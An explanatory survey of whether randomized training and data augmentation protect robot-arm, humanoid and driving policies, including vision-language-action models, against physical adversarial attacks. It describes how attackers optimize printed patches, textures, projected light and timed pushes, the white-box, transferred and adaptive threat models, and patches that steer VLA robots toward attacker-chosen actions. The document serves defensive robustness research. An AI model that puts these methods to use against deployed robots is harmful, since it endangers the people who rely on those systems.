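# Does domain randomization or data augmentation protect robot and driving policies against physical adversarial attacks?

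## What randomized training is and what a physical attacker does

Domain randomization means training a robot or driving system in simulation while randomly varying the textures, lights, camera positions, sensor noise or physics of each scene, so that what the system learns will still work outside the simulator. Data augmentation has a similar aim but alters existing images, by shifting their colors, adding noise, cropping them or covering part of them. A physical adversarial perturbation is a change to the world, or to the signal that reaches a sensor, that somebody has optimized to make such a system fail. The most familiar kind is a printed pattern in view of a camera. People use "robust" both for systems that cope with random variation and for systems that withstand attacks, but it is far from obvious that training for the first produces the second.

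### Policies, simulators and the gap between them

The attack targets a *policy*, the learned function that turns sensor readings into actions. For a robot arm, the readings are usually images from one or more cameras, sometimes with joint positions, and the actions are small movements of the arm and gripper. A policy can learn by imitating recorded demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Because trial and error on real hardware is very slow and can be dangerous, much of it happens in simulators.

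No simulator matches the world exactly. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, attribute this "reality gap" to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, wrong parameter values and the approximations of numerical solvers. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, and a policy trained with too little friction may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Simulated images also differ from real ones, because a simple renderer misses much of the detail and noise in a camera picture.

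Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used a more varied simulator rather than a more accurate one. They trained a network to locate simple geometric objects on a table, using only rendered pictures. For each picture, the simulator randomly chose new textures for every surface (a flat color, a gradient or a checker pattern), new lights, up to ten distracting objects, and a camera position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm. The pictures did not need to look realistic. On real photographs the network was accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot using its estimates picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials.

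This network only detected objects, and ordinary motion-planning software planned the robot's movements, so the result that gave domain randomization its name does not concern a policy that maps images directly to actions. In the closest earlier work that Tobin and colleagues cite, Sadeghi and Levine trained such a policy for a drone in varied simulated scenes and flew it in real hallways. Muratore and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot.

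Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization to see what each contributed. Accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Without distracting objects in training, the average error rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm on real images that contained such objects, but only from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm on images without them. So the detector tolerated clutter because it had trained on it, and random textures and lights alone were not enough.

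Data augmentation edits only the finished image, so it takes little compute and works on real recordings, where there is no simulator to rerun. Domain randomization changes the scene before it is rendered, so shadows move, objects hide one another differently, and the physics can change as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied ten augmentations, including random crops, shifts, rotations, color jitter and "cutout", which puts a small black or colored box over part of the frame. It applied them to frames the policy had already collected, using the same change for every frame in a short sequence so that motion stayed readable.

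Domain randomization and data augmentation overlap. Tobin's domain randomization included image noise, which is also a form of augmentation, and *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists domain randomization as one kind of augmentation. Cutout is especially relevant to physical attacks because the colored box it places over part of the frame resembles an unoptimized adversarial patch.

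### Where the hope of wider protection comes from

Tobin and colleagues hypothesized that, with enough variety in simulation, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". One might expect an attacker's pattern to look like another variation too. A policy trained among thousands of checkerboards and brightly colored gradients has presumably learned to disregard surface color, and a printed patch is mostly surface color.

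Lee and colleagues expected randomized training to help agents resist adversarial attacks. They passed training images through a small network whose weights they redrew at random at every iteration, which scrambles colors and textures but leaves shapes largely in place. They then tested the agents with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts the pixels in a single step to make the agent's preferred action less likely. In a small version of the platform game CoinRun, the attack cut an ordinary agent's success rate from 100% to 61.5%, while the randomized agent's fell only to 88.0%. In a larger version, the ordinary agent ended at 77.4% and the randomized agent at 84.4%. In a three-dimensional maze, both lost about half their score.

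The gain is clear in one setting and small in the others. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack used as the simplest of the gradient attacks. The attack also altered pixels directly, so the result provides little evidence about an object that someone puts in a room.

More persuasive evidence came from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), in which a five-fingered hand at OpenAI manipulated a Rubik's cube after training only in simulation. The training method, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulated environment and widens the range of a parameter, such as cube size or gravity, whenever performance at the edge of the current range is good enough. Randomization worked for its original purpose, transferring what was learned in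 simulation to the real world. It reduced the vision model's average error in judging the real cube's orientation from 128.83° to 7.81°, although the model trained without it did better in simulation. With sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces, the best policy completed half of a standard scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two.

The team then made the task harder by putting a rubber glove on the hand, tying fingers together, draping a blanket over the hand and cube, and poking the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy was not trained on any of these conditions, but it still managed several face turns and flips under each one.

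This is limited evidence of robustness to attack. Akkaya and colleagues did not count successes under the disturbances. More importantly, people picked the glove and the giraffe by hand, and nobody searched for the poke and timing that would make this policy drop the cube. Training did include a component labeled "adversarial", but it used random networks instead of a trained opponent. The policy's memory probably explains part of its resilience. When the researchers changed the simulated physics mid-trial, failures jumped and then declined as the policy adjusted. A glove stays on long enough for that adjustment, but an attacker need not give the policy that time.

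### What a physical attacker can change, know and want

Early attacks on image recognition changed pixel values by amounts too small to notice. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that doing this to a working robot would require breaking into the camera system. Altering something the camera looks at is more practical. An *adversarial patch* is an optimized flat pattern that an attacker can print and place in view. An *adversarial texture* is an optimized pattern over the surface of a three-dimensional object, such as a whole T-shirt, so it can work from every side.

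Some attacks require no physical contact. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) lists lasers, shadows and reflected light as examples, and *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes projectors and infrared light that deceive driver-assistance systems. For a walking robot, the perturbation can instead be a well-timed push.

Physical patterns are often conspicuous because they must keep working as light, distance and angle change. Attackers commonly make patterns robust to these changes with *expectation over transformation* (EOT), a form of domain randomization that optimizes a pattern for its average effect over random views, lighting and placements.

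Physical attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the policy as well as in what the attacker can touch. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker uses the policy's parameters to compute the pattern. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers this case and a weaker one, in which the attacker can only submit images and instructions to the policy and see the actions it returns. In both cases the attacker may place one patch in the robot's view but may not alter the model, its training data, the robot's state or its instructions. A *transferred attack* needs no access to the target policy. In *VLA-Hijack* (2026), for example, the attacker optimizes a patch on one surrogate model and uses it unchanged on others.

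Attacks also differ in their goal. The patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* are meant to drive the robot toward an action the attacker chooses. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) aim only to make the robot fail its task in any way. This easier goal needs a further check, because any strange object in front of a camera can cause failures by covering something or by being new. Researchers therefore test a *random control*, an unoptimized pattern of the same size in the same place, to separate these failures from the effect of optimization.

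### The models and the test bed

Much of the recent evidence concerns *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large models that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides them into a visual encoder, a language model that combines the image with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the movement. Adversarial images enter mainly through the encoder, which developers usually take from an existing image model and retrain lightly or not at all. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so "randomized training" will often mean augmented or more varied recordings, and only sometimes new simulated scenes.

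The usual test bed is LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial suite, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, but the objects' positions vary; the Object suite varies which object to pick up, and the Goal suite varies the task but keeps the scene fixed (*LIBERO*, 2023). The Long suite contains longer tasks.

LIBERO tests run in *closed loop*, meaning the policy's actions change what its cameras record next. Feeding the policy recorded frames instead and measuring how far its actions shift can badly understate an attack. On the Spatial suite, Pang and colleagues scored how closely the actions of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, matched its actions on clean images, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.52 with a random patch and only slightly lower, 0.48, with an optimized one. In closed loop, the same model completed 66.2% of its attempts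 with the random patch and 39.0% with the optimized one. Each small error shifts the arm, which changes the next image, so the errors accumulate.

### Three claims behind the word "robust"

The weakest claim is robustness to natural variation, where nobody is trying to cause a failure. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera, lighting, background, image noise, object layout, starting pose and wording of LIBERO tasks. Changing only the camera view cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a successor of OpenVLA, from 97.1% to 59.7%, and that of π0, another VLA, from 94.2% to 15.8%. Progress since then has been quick. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites overall LIBERO-Plus scores of 85.7% for π0.5, the successor of π0, and 83.9% for VLANeXt, although VLANeXt's developers chose its design by its score on the same benchmark.

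Pang and colleagues tested robustness to a different kind of attack, one transferred from another model. They optimized patches on the public vision-language models from which developers had built three VLAs, without using the VLAs themselves. The patch covered 5% of the image. The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites for patches optimized with LIBERO images.

| Condition | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
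|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75% | 93.08% | 96.6% |
| Random noise patch | 48.98% | 67.55% | 94.6% |
| Plain grey patch | 48.15% | 74.35% | 94.4% |
| Transferred patch | 33.2% | 45.95% | 93.6% |

For OpenVLA and UniVLA, unoptimized noise accounts for more than half of the total loss. That is the portion one would expect cutout or random distractors to reduce, and a study without a random control would credit all of it to the attack. (These tests ran in simulation, with no physical robot.)

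The π0.5 column doesn't establish that the model is robust to adversarial patches, because none of the patches in the comparison were optimized against it. The model does well under natural variation, and these patches hardly affect it. Pang and colleagues suggest that its extensive retraining moved it away from the public model, and that it smooths out disturbances because it produces actions by repeatedly refining a noisy draft. Both are reasons why a patch made on another model fails. Even so, a different patch, optimized on OpenVLA with full access, did bring π0.5 down to 82.9%.

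In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows what the defense is and optimizes a new attack against the defended policy. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot under random pushes of up to 100 newtons, then trained an adversary to choose when and where to push with the same maximum force. The robot withstood larger pushes than one trained without randomization, but the adversary still made it fall.

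A policy that withstands every adaptive attack within some limit also withstands every transferred attack within that limit, because an adaptive attacker could use the same pattern. A policy that withstands transferred attacks may still fail against adaptive ones. One failed adaptive attack does not prove that a policy is robust, because the search may have been poor. Only a *certified defense* comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. Schott and colleagues class domain randomization as general-purpose robustness, and *adversarial training*, which uses perturbations optimized against the model as it learns, as a method specific to attacks.

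An attacker who has a copy of the policy and a reason to make it fail will design a patch for that policy instead of reusing one made for another. Whether randomized training protects a robot or a car against a physical attacker therefore depends mainly on how well the trained policy withstands these adaptive attacks.

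## Why training on random variation can leave the worst case open

Domain randomization and adversarial training both train a policy on altered scenes. Randomization improves the policy's average performance over the alterations, while adversarial training improves its performance under the most harmful one. An adaptive attacker searches for the most harmful alteration, so how well randomization protects the policy depends on how closely its average and worst-case performance are related. They can be fairly closely related when the alterations have only a few adjustable settings, but they usually are not when the attacker uses a printed patch.

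### An average and a maximum

Muratore and colleagues write domain randomization as maximizing a policy's expected return, the sum of its rewards with later rewards counting for less. Written as a loss, where lower is better, the problem is:

minimize over θ: E[ L(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, ξ denotes everything the simulator randomizes, and p is the distribution of ξ. L(θ, ξ) is the policy's loss in scene ξ, and E is the average over scenes drawn from p. Data augmentation has the same form, with ξ as the random change to a recorded image.

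Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside the average. They wrote the problem for image classifiers; for a policy it becomes:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(θ, ξ, δ) ], with ξ drawn from p and the maximum over all δ in S

Here δ is a perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as every pattern that fits in a certain square. The maximum is reached at the δ that hurts the current policy most, so training has to search for new attacks as θ changes.

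In this formula, the attacker can choose a different perturbation δ for each scene. An attacker who leaves one printed patch on a table has to use the same δ in every scene and is therefore weaker. So a policy with a low loss under this formula also has a low average loss under any single printed patch in S.

If the simulator also draws its perturbations at random from S, their average loss can't exceed the maximum, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a policy fails completely in one scene out of a million and works in the rest, that failure barely raises the average loss, and training may never include the scene. An attacker who can build that scene can make the policy fail every time.

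Training for average performance is still sensible when nobody is choosing the scene to cause harm. Control engineers have long designed for the worst case, an approach called robust control. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) notes that robust control has guarantees that domain randomization largely lacks, but often produces overly cautious controllers. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, randomization over a well-chosen distribution improves with more data at the best possible asymptotic rate. The best known bound for robust control is worse, and the paper conjectures that this is because robust control is more cautious.

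### A patch with 7,500 choices

A simple model shows how far apart the average and the maximum can be. Suppose a policy multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and makes a mistake if something shifts the score too far. A patch covers 50 × 50 pixels with three color values each, or 7,500 values, and the attacker can set each value to plus or minus one unit. Each weight is either +1 or −1, in an irregular pattern.

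An attacker who knows the weights gives every value in the patch the same sign as its weight. Each of the 7,500 values then adds one unit to the score, for a total shift of 7,500. In a random patch, most of the positive and negative contributions cancel. The shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of √7,500, or about 87 units.

A random patch is very unlikely to come close to the effect of the aligned one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, gives a probability of at most exp(−f²n/2) that a random patch reaches a fraction f of the aligned effect, where n is the number of values. For a tenth of the effect and 7,500 values, that is exp(−37.5), or about 5 in 10^17. A training run that drew a billion random patches would have less than one chance in ten million of including even one such patch. The average loss therefore gives practically no information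 about how the policy would handle one.

An attacker can compute the aligned patch rather than find it by chance. In the linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is the list of weights, and the signs of those weights give the patch. This calculation is the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Lee and colleagues used on their randomized game agents.

Mądry and colleagues searched for perturbations that fool deep networks by taking many small gradient steps to increase the loss. They started from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the searches ended at similarly high losses, well above the loss at a random point. Harmful perturbations can therefore be nearly impossible to hit by chance but easy to find by search from almost any starting point.

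The linear model leaves out a lot, and some of what it omits helps the defender. Simulators draw flat colors, gradients and checkerboards rather than choosing each pixel independently. If all the weights had the same sign, the aligned patch would be plain white, and a simulator that draws flat colors would produce it almost immediately. Irregular signs rule this out, but a trained network's weights are neither uniform nor irregular, so structured textures may come closer to the worst case than independent noise does.

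Printing, distance and blur also reduce the number of independent values in a patch. If only single-color blocks of 5 × 5 pixels survive, the patch has 300 such values instead of 7,500. The bound on the chance that a random patch reaches a tenth of the aligned effect then rises to 22%, so training could well include such mild attacks. For half the aligned effect, however, the bound is again about 5 in 10^17, so training would still miss the strong attacks.

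An 87-fold difference in score also doesn't mean an 87-fold difference in failures. Networks are nonlinear, so a strong pattern may add little once the policy has already made its mistake. Random patches do some harm too, as the noise patches did to OpenVLA. The robot-arm measurements discussed later are a better guide to the size of the gap than this calculation.

### An attacker with two or three choices

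Suppose instead that the attacker can only adjust the angle and brightness of a lamp. If each has 20 settings that make a difference, there are 400 combinations. The probability that 10,000 random draws miss a given combination is (399/400)^10,000, or about 10^-11, and the probability that they miss at least one of the 400 is below one in 100 million. Random training will therefore almost certainly include the worst case many times.

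The advantage disappears quickly as settings are added. Five settings with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations, and 10,000 draws can cover at most 0.3% of them. The patch, with 7,500 two-way choices, has about 10^2,258 possible patterns. Coverage depends much more on how many independent choices the attacker has than on how varied the training scenes look to a person.

A model can meet the worst case in training and still not learn to handle it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% horizontally and vertically. They tried all 775 combinations on a grid and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got every one right. Their datasets included CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs and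 many more classes. "Worst of 10" training draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which is a rough form of adversarial training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, random transformation | CIFAR-10, worst on grid | ImageNet, random transformation | ImageNet, worst on grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.9% | 2.8% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.9% | 58.9% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
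| Worst of 10 | 92.4% | 69.2% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random augmentation gave most of the available protection on CIFAR-10 but almost none against the worst case on ImageNet, even though the attacker stayed within the range of transformations used in training. One reason may be that the harmful angles are scattered. A classifier can be right at two nearby angles and wrong in between, and errors over such a narrow range barely change the average loss.

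Random draws can do better if training uses them differently. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 but trained with a penalty for any change in the network's output between an image and its randomly transformed copy. Worst-case accuracy rose from 58.3% to 73.5%, slightly above the 71.2% from worst-of-10 training without a penalty. Worst-of-10 training with the penalty reached 77.5%. They chose the penalty's strength by its worst-case score on the test images, so the figures with a penalty are probably slightly too high.

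Control policies can also fail to learn to handle the full range of conditions they train on. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, while randomizing only its friction and mass. Across the range it had trained on, the policy earned an average reward of 3,864, against 5,659 for a policy trained with no randomization. It had become good at low friction but performed worse elsewhere. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, randomization worked as intended, and on two other simulated robots it gave the best average of all the methods compared. The failure is therefore avoidable, but it can occur even with only two randomized parameters and no attacker.

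Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) found something similar with background colors in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart against backgrounds drawn from half of all possible colors. When they varied only the background's red and blue components, within the training range, the agent's scores still differed widely from color to color. A second agent, trained on a white background with a penalty for changing its internal representation when the color changed, scored consistently well.

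Random training may protect a policy when the attacker has only a few settings to choose from, but someone still has to check that the policy learned to handle them. With so few settings, a grid search can check this directly.

### What training with noise does achieve

None of this means that random training is useless against an attacker. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little random noise to a network's inputs has nearly the same effect as leaving the inputs alone and penalizing sensitivity. For a squared-error loss, the result is:

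loss with noise ≈ ordinary loss + η² × ½ × average of Σ(∂y/∂x)²

Here η² is the variance of the noise, and ∂y/∂x measures how much an output y changes when an input x changes slightly. The sum is over all inputs and outputs, and the average is over the training data. Training with noise therefore makes the network's outputs less sensitive to small input changes near the training examples, so an attacker's small changes there have less effect.

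The derivation assumes small noise, though, and an adversarial patch is a large change to the pixels it covers. The penalty is also an average over the data, so high sensitivity in a few unusual situations adds little to it.

Noise training can also fail to reduce the worst case in a perfectly linear model, where the size of the noise doesn't matter. Its penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, while the attacker's best shift depends on the sum of their absolute sizes, and the first can shrink without the second. For example, a policy might have to give a score of 1 to a complete marking spread over 7,500 pixel values. It could read a single value with weight 1, or all of them with weight 1/7,500 each. Random changes of plus or minus one unit to each value shift the first score by 1 and the second by about 0.012. Noise training strongly favors the second solution because its penalty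 is 7,500 times smaller, but an attacker who controls all the values can shift either score by 1.

A network can learn to ignore random patterns and still be vulnerable to optimized ones. It averages over many inputs, so random changes cancel, but an optimized pattern is designed so that its changes don't. To reduce the worst case as well, the policy would have to respond less to the marking or rely on something the attacker can't reach, such as its joint sensors.

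Spreading the response across the image does help if the attacker controls only part of it. In the linear model with equal weights everywhere, a patch over 5% of the image controls only 5% of the total weight. This is a reasonable argument for adding noise and covering random areas during training, but it doesn't guarantee protection for a deep network, which can respond strongly to a small region that contains the right pattern.

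Slaoui and colleagues used a policy's sensitivity to bound how much a visual change can change its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over time. The returns in two versions of a scene differ by at most 2rKd/(1−γ)², where r is the largest possible reward per step, d is the greatest difference between the two versions of an image, K is the policy's sensitivity (the most its action probabilities can change per unit of visual difference), and γ is the discount factor for later rewards.

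Lower sensitivity tightens the bound. But with γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bound rules nothing out once the visual change can alter the action probabilities by 1%, because small differences in action add up over many steps. K also refers only to the variations that the randomization includes, and an optimized patch outside that set can have a much larger effect.

### From errors under noise to adversarial errors

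Random and adversarial errors are nevertheless related, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how. Suppose a linear classifier is wrong with probability μ when each pixel value receives normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

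Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so a probability of 1% gives −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy version lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads to the nearest error.

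According to the formula, fewer errors under noise also mean better protection, but d grows slowly as μ falls. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60. Even then, the attacker needs a change only about one-ninth the size of the typical noise.

Real networks roughly followed this relation in most of the tests by Ford and colleagues. Training with noise moved the nearest errors further from the original inputs, and adversarial training moved them further still. The one exception was an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, which withstood small attacks better but handled noise no better.

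They also had a result for noisy images that holds for any model, linear or not. If the model misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of those versions lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Removing the nearby errors would require removing nearly all errors under noise, which training with noise doesn't do. One network trained at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

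*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared random and adversarial training more directly, using CIFAR-10. The table gives results for one network architecture and four kinds of training. "Tail" training concentrates on the random perturbations with the highest losses. The noise column gives the share of random perturbations, up to 0.03 per pixel value, that did not change a correct answer. The attack columns give accuracy on all test images.

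| Training | Clean images | Random noise | Gradient attack, 20 steps | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Tail of random noise | 89.9% | 98.7% | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 49.5% | 46.3% |

The network trained on random noise handled that noise almost perfectly but had no measurable protection against the strongest attack. Adversarial training also protected against random noise, as we would expect given that the average loss cannot exceed the maximum. This protection extended to noise much larger than the perturbations used in the attacks. With random noise four times as large, the adversarially trained network kept 94.9% of its correct answers, while the noise-trained network kept 70.5%. However, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage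 points.

The zeros are consistent with the moderate gain found by Ford and colleagues, who trained with much stronger noise, with standard deviations up to 0.4, and measured the distance to the nearest error. An error can move further away and still be within the attacker's reach. Both comparisons concern image classifiers and small changes to every pixel, so the percentages don't carry over to a robot that faces a printed patch.

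Tail training uses nearly the same idea as the worst-of-10 method, which chooses the most harmful of a few random draws. That method added about 20 percentage points of worst-case accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker could choose three settings. Against tail training, the attacker could choose 3,072 pixel values, so even the most harmful random draws were far from the worst case. The protection disappeared under the strongest attack, although the 33.5% accuracy under the 20-step attack would have looked like real robustness if testing had stopped there.

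Some researchers now aim for a point between average-case and worst-case robustness. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate adversarial examples but give the most extreme ones less weight, which increases the share of randomly perturbed inputs that a classifier classifies correctly. That is a reasonable goal when the perturbations are random, but an attacker with a copy of the policy would use the extreme ones.

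## Choosing what to randomize and knowing what it covers

Anyone who trains a policy with randomization has to choose what to vary, how far and how often. These choices determine which natural changes the policy is prepared for. The training may also help against an attacker who can make only those kinds of changes.

### What each kind of variation covers

Textures usually come from large collections. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a library of 11,000. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) gave some surface in the scene a new material about once a second. Camera poses vary much less. Jin and colleagues moved the camera by at most 1 cm, and *VLK* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved it by up to 2 cm and 3°. *InternData-A1* (2025), a synthetic dataset for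 robot training, allows up to 5 cm and 5°.

| What varies | How designers sample it | Natural change it prepares for | Attacks of a similar form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures and backgrounds | Random materials or images on walls, tables and objects | New rooms, tablecloths, object colors | Adversarial patches and textures |
| Lighting | Random lamp position, color and brightness, or color shifts in the finished image | Time of day, different lamps | Spotlights, projected images |
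| Camera pose | Small random shifts and turns, sometimes a different focal length | A bumped or remounted camera | Somebody moving the camera |
| Sensor noise | Noise and blur of random strength | Poor sensors, fast motion | Lasers, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound aimed at the camera |
| Distracting objects | Random number, shape and position of irrelevant objects | Clutter | Misleading objects, adversarial textures |
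| Random patches or covered areas | A plain or noisy rectangle in a random place | Something blocking the view | Adversarial patches |

Randomizing surface textures rarely produces anything close to an adversarial patch, because a patch has too many independent pixel values for random sampling to cover. Training with random patches mainly makes the policy more robust to having part of its view blocked.

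Varying the camera and the lights doesn't close this gap. The attacker in *VLAGuard* (2026) uses EOT with changes in rotation, size, position, perspective, lighting and sensor noise, which are much the same things a designer would vary in training.

Distracting objects can do great harm without any optimized pattern. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a "phantom robot" attack, which adds a second robot arm to the scene. Under this attack, OpenVLA completed at most 7% of its attempts in any LIBERO suite, and π0 completed between 25% and 61%. A simulator that scatters cups and boxes on the table would never produce this scene, so a designer would have to think of adding robot arms to the distractors.

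Training on a variation can cover less than the variation's name suggests. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed eleven properties of a simulated robot's hardware and setup. It compared OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, a version that the LIBERO-Plus team trained further on its own variations. The extra training raised success from 70.1% to 86.7% when the scene camera was turned, from 59.0% to 78.7% when it was moved, and by about five points with a different lens. It made a difference of two points or less for the other eight changes, including a shift of the camera on the robot's wrist, so the benefit of training with one camera did not carry over to the other.

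Augmentation can also help a policy handle changes it didn't target. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a video generator to redraw recorded demonstrations with new colors, materials and backgrounds, while keeping the outlines and the recorded actions. On a sample of LIBERO-Plus tasks, this raised success by 22.5 points under new camera views and 12.1 points under sensor noise, although the edits targeted neither. Success under new lighting didn't improve, even though many of the edits were meant to change the lighting. A list of what training varied is therefore only a rough guide to what the policy can handle.

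### Gains on natural variation

Xue and colleagues trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to open doors using an ordinary color camera. They trained versions with six levels of visual randomization and tested each on unseen doors. Each figure below comes from 120 trials. Without randomization, every surface was the same reflective gray. "Varied lighting" means surrounding the scene with images picked at random from a set of more than 5,000 showing indoor and outdoor places.

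| Visual randomization | Push door, lever | Pull door, lever | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Solid colors, varied lighting | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 10% of materials | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| 10% of materials, varied lighting | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All materials | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All materials, varied lighting | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Most of the gain came from having some variety. With solid colors, similar to the textures Tobin and colleagues used in 2017, the policy succeeded in about two-thirds of attempts. With varied lighting, going from 10% of the materials to all of them added only three to eight percentage points. The full version also opened real doors in 83% of attempts, about as often as experts controlling the same robot remotely (80%). None of these doors carried a pattern designed to mislead the policy.

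In the VLK study, Wang and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk to named objects and carry boxes, using images rendered inside 3D reconstructions of real rooms. They compared four versions, which differed in what was randomized during training, by testing walking in simulation under random changes in lighting and camera. Success was 41% with no randomization, 48% with camera variation, 87% with lighting variation and 90% with both. Because the test used the same kinds of change as the training, it shows that the training worked for those changes but not how far the benefit extends. On the physical robot, the complete system succeeded in 39 of 40 walking trials.

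Jin and colleagues got a very different ranking. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on five simulated two-armed tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task, and tested it on a real robot without further training. The whole study included more than 10,000 real trials. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The first results column includes tests with new backgrounds, lights, objects and distractors.

| What training varied | All real tests | Plain scene | Scene with distractors |
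|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 23.0% | 7.2% |
| Backgrounds | 15.4% | 24.0% | 8.8% |
| Camera position | 20.8% | 34.5% | 13.3% |
| Table height | 26.6% | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| All five | 37.8% | 50.0% | 24.0% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that spatial variation matters more than appearance. Varying the table height by up to 3 cm helped more than anything else, and it helped more than training with distractors even in scenes that contained them. This may be because, without spatial variation, the policy usually failed even when nothing was in its way (the plain-scene column), so distractors could not lower its success rate much further. Much of the ranking probably reflects how much the simulated table and camera differed from the real ones.

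That would also explain the disagreement with the VLK study. Wang and colleagues tested in simulation with the same rendering used in training, so the geometry already matched and lighting was the larger change. A designer who copies either ranking may therefore randomize the wrong factor for a different robot.

Other evidence does suggest that geometry matters for robot arms. In tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with new backgrounds and 88.7% with new lighting, but in far fewer when the camera was moved. In *AffordSim* (2026), a real robot running π0.5 had to put a banana on a plate. Removing variation in object position from its training cut success from 50% to 10%, while removing background variation cut it to 30%. With ten trials per setting, only the larger drop is much evidence of an effect.

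Reinforcement learning can also improve transfer without randomization. When Jin and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator, average success on the real robot rose from 5.6% to 33.4%, nearly as high as with imitation and all five kinds of variation. Adding randomization to the reinforcement learning raised it to 42.8%.

They also compared drawing a new variation for every episode with drawing one for every frame. Per-frame sampling raised real-world success by an average of about six points for camera position, six for backgrounds and one for lighting. They kept table height and distractors fixed within each episode because changing them midway would disrupt the task.

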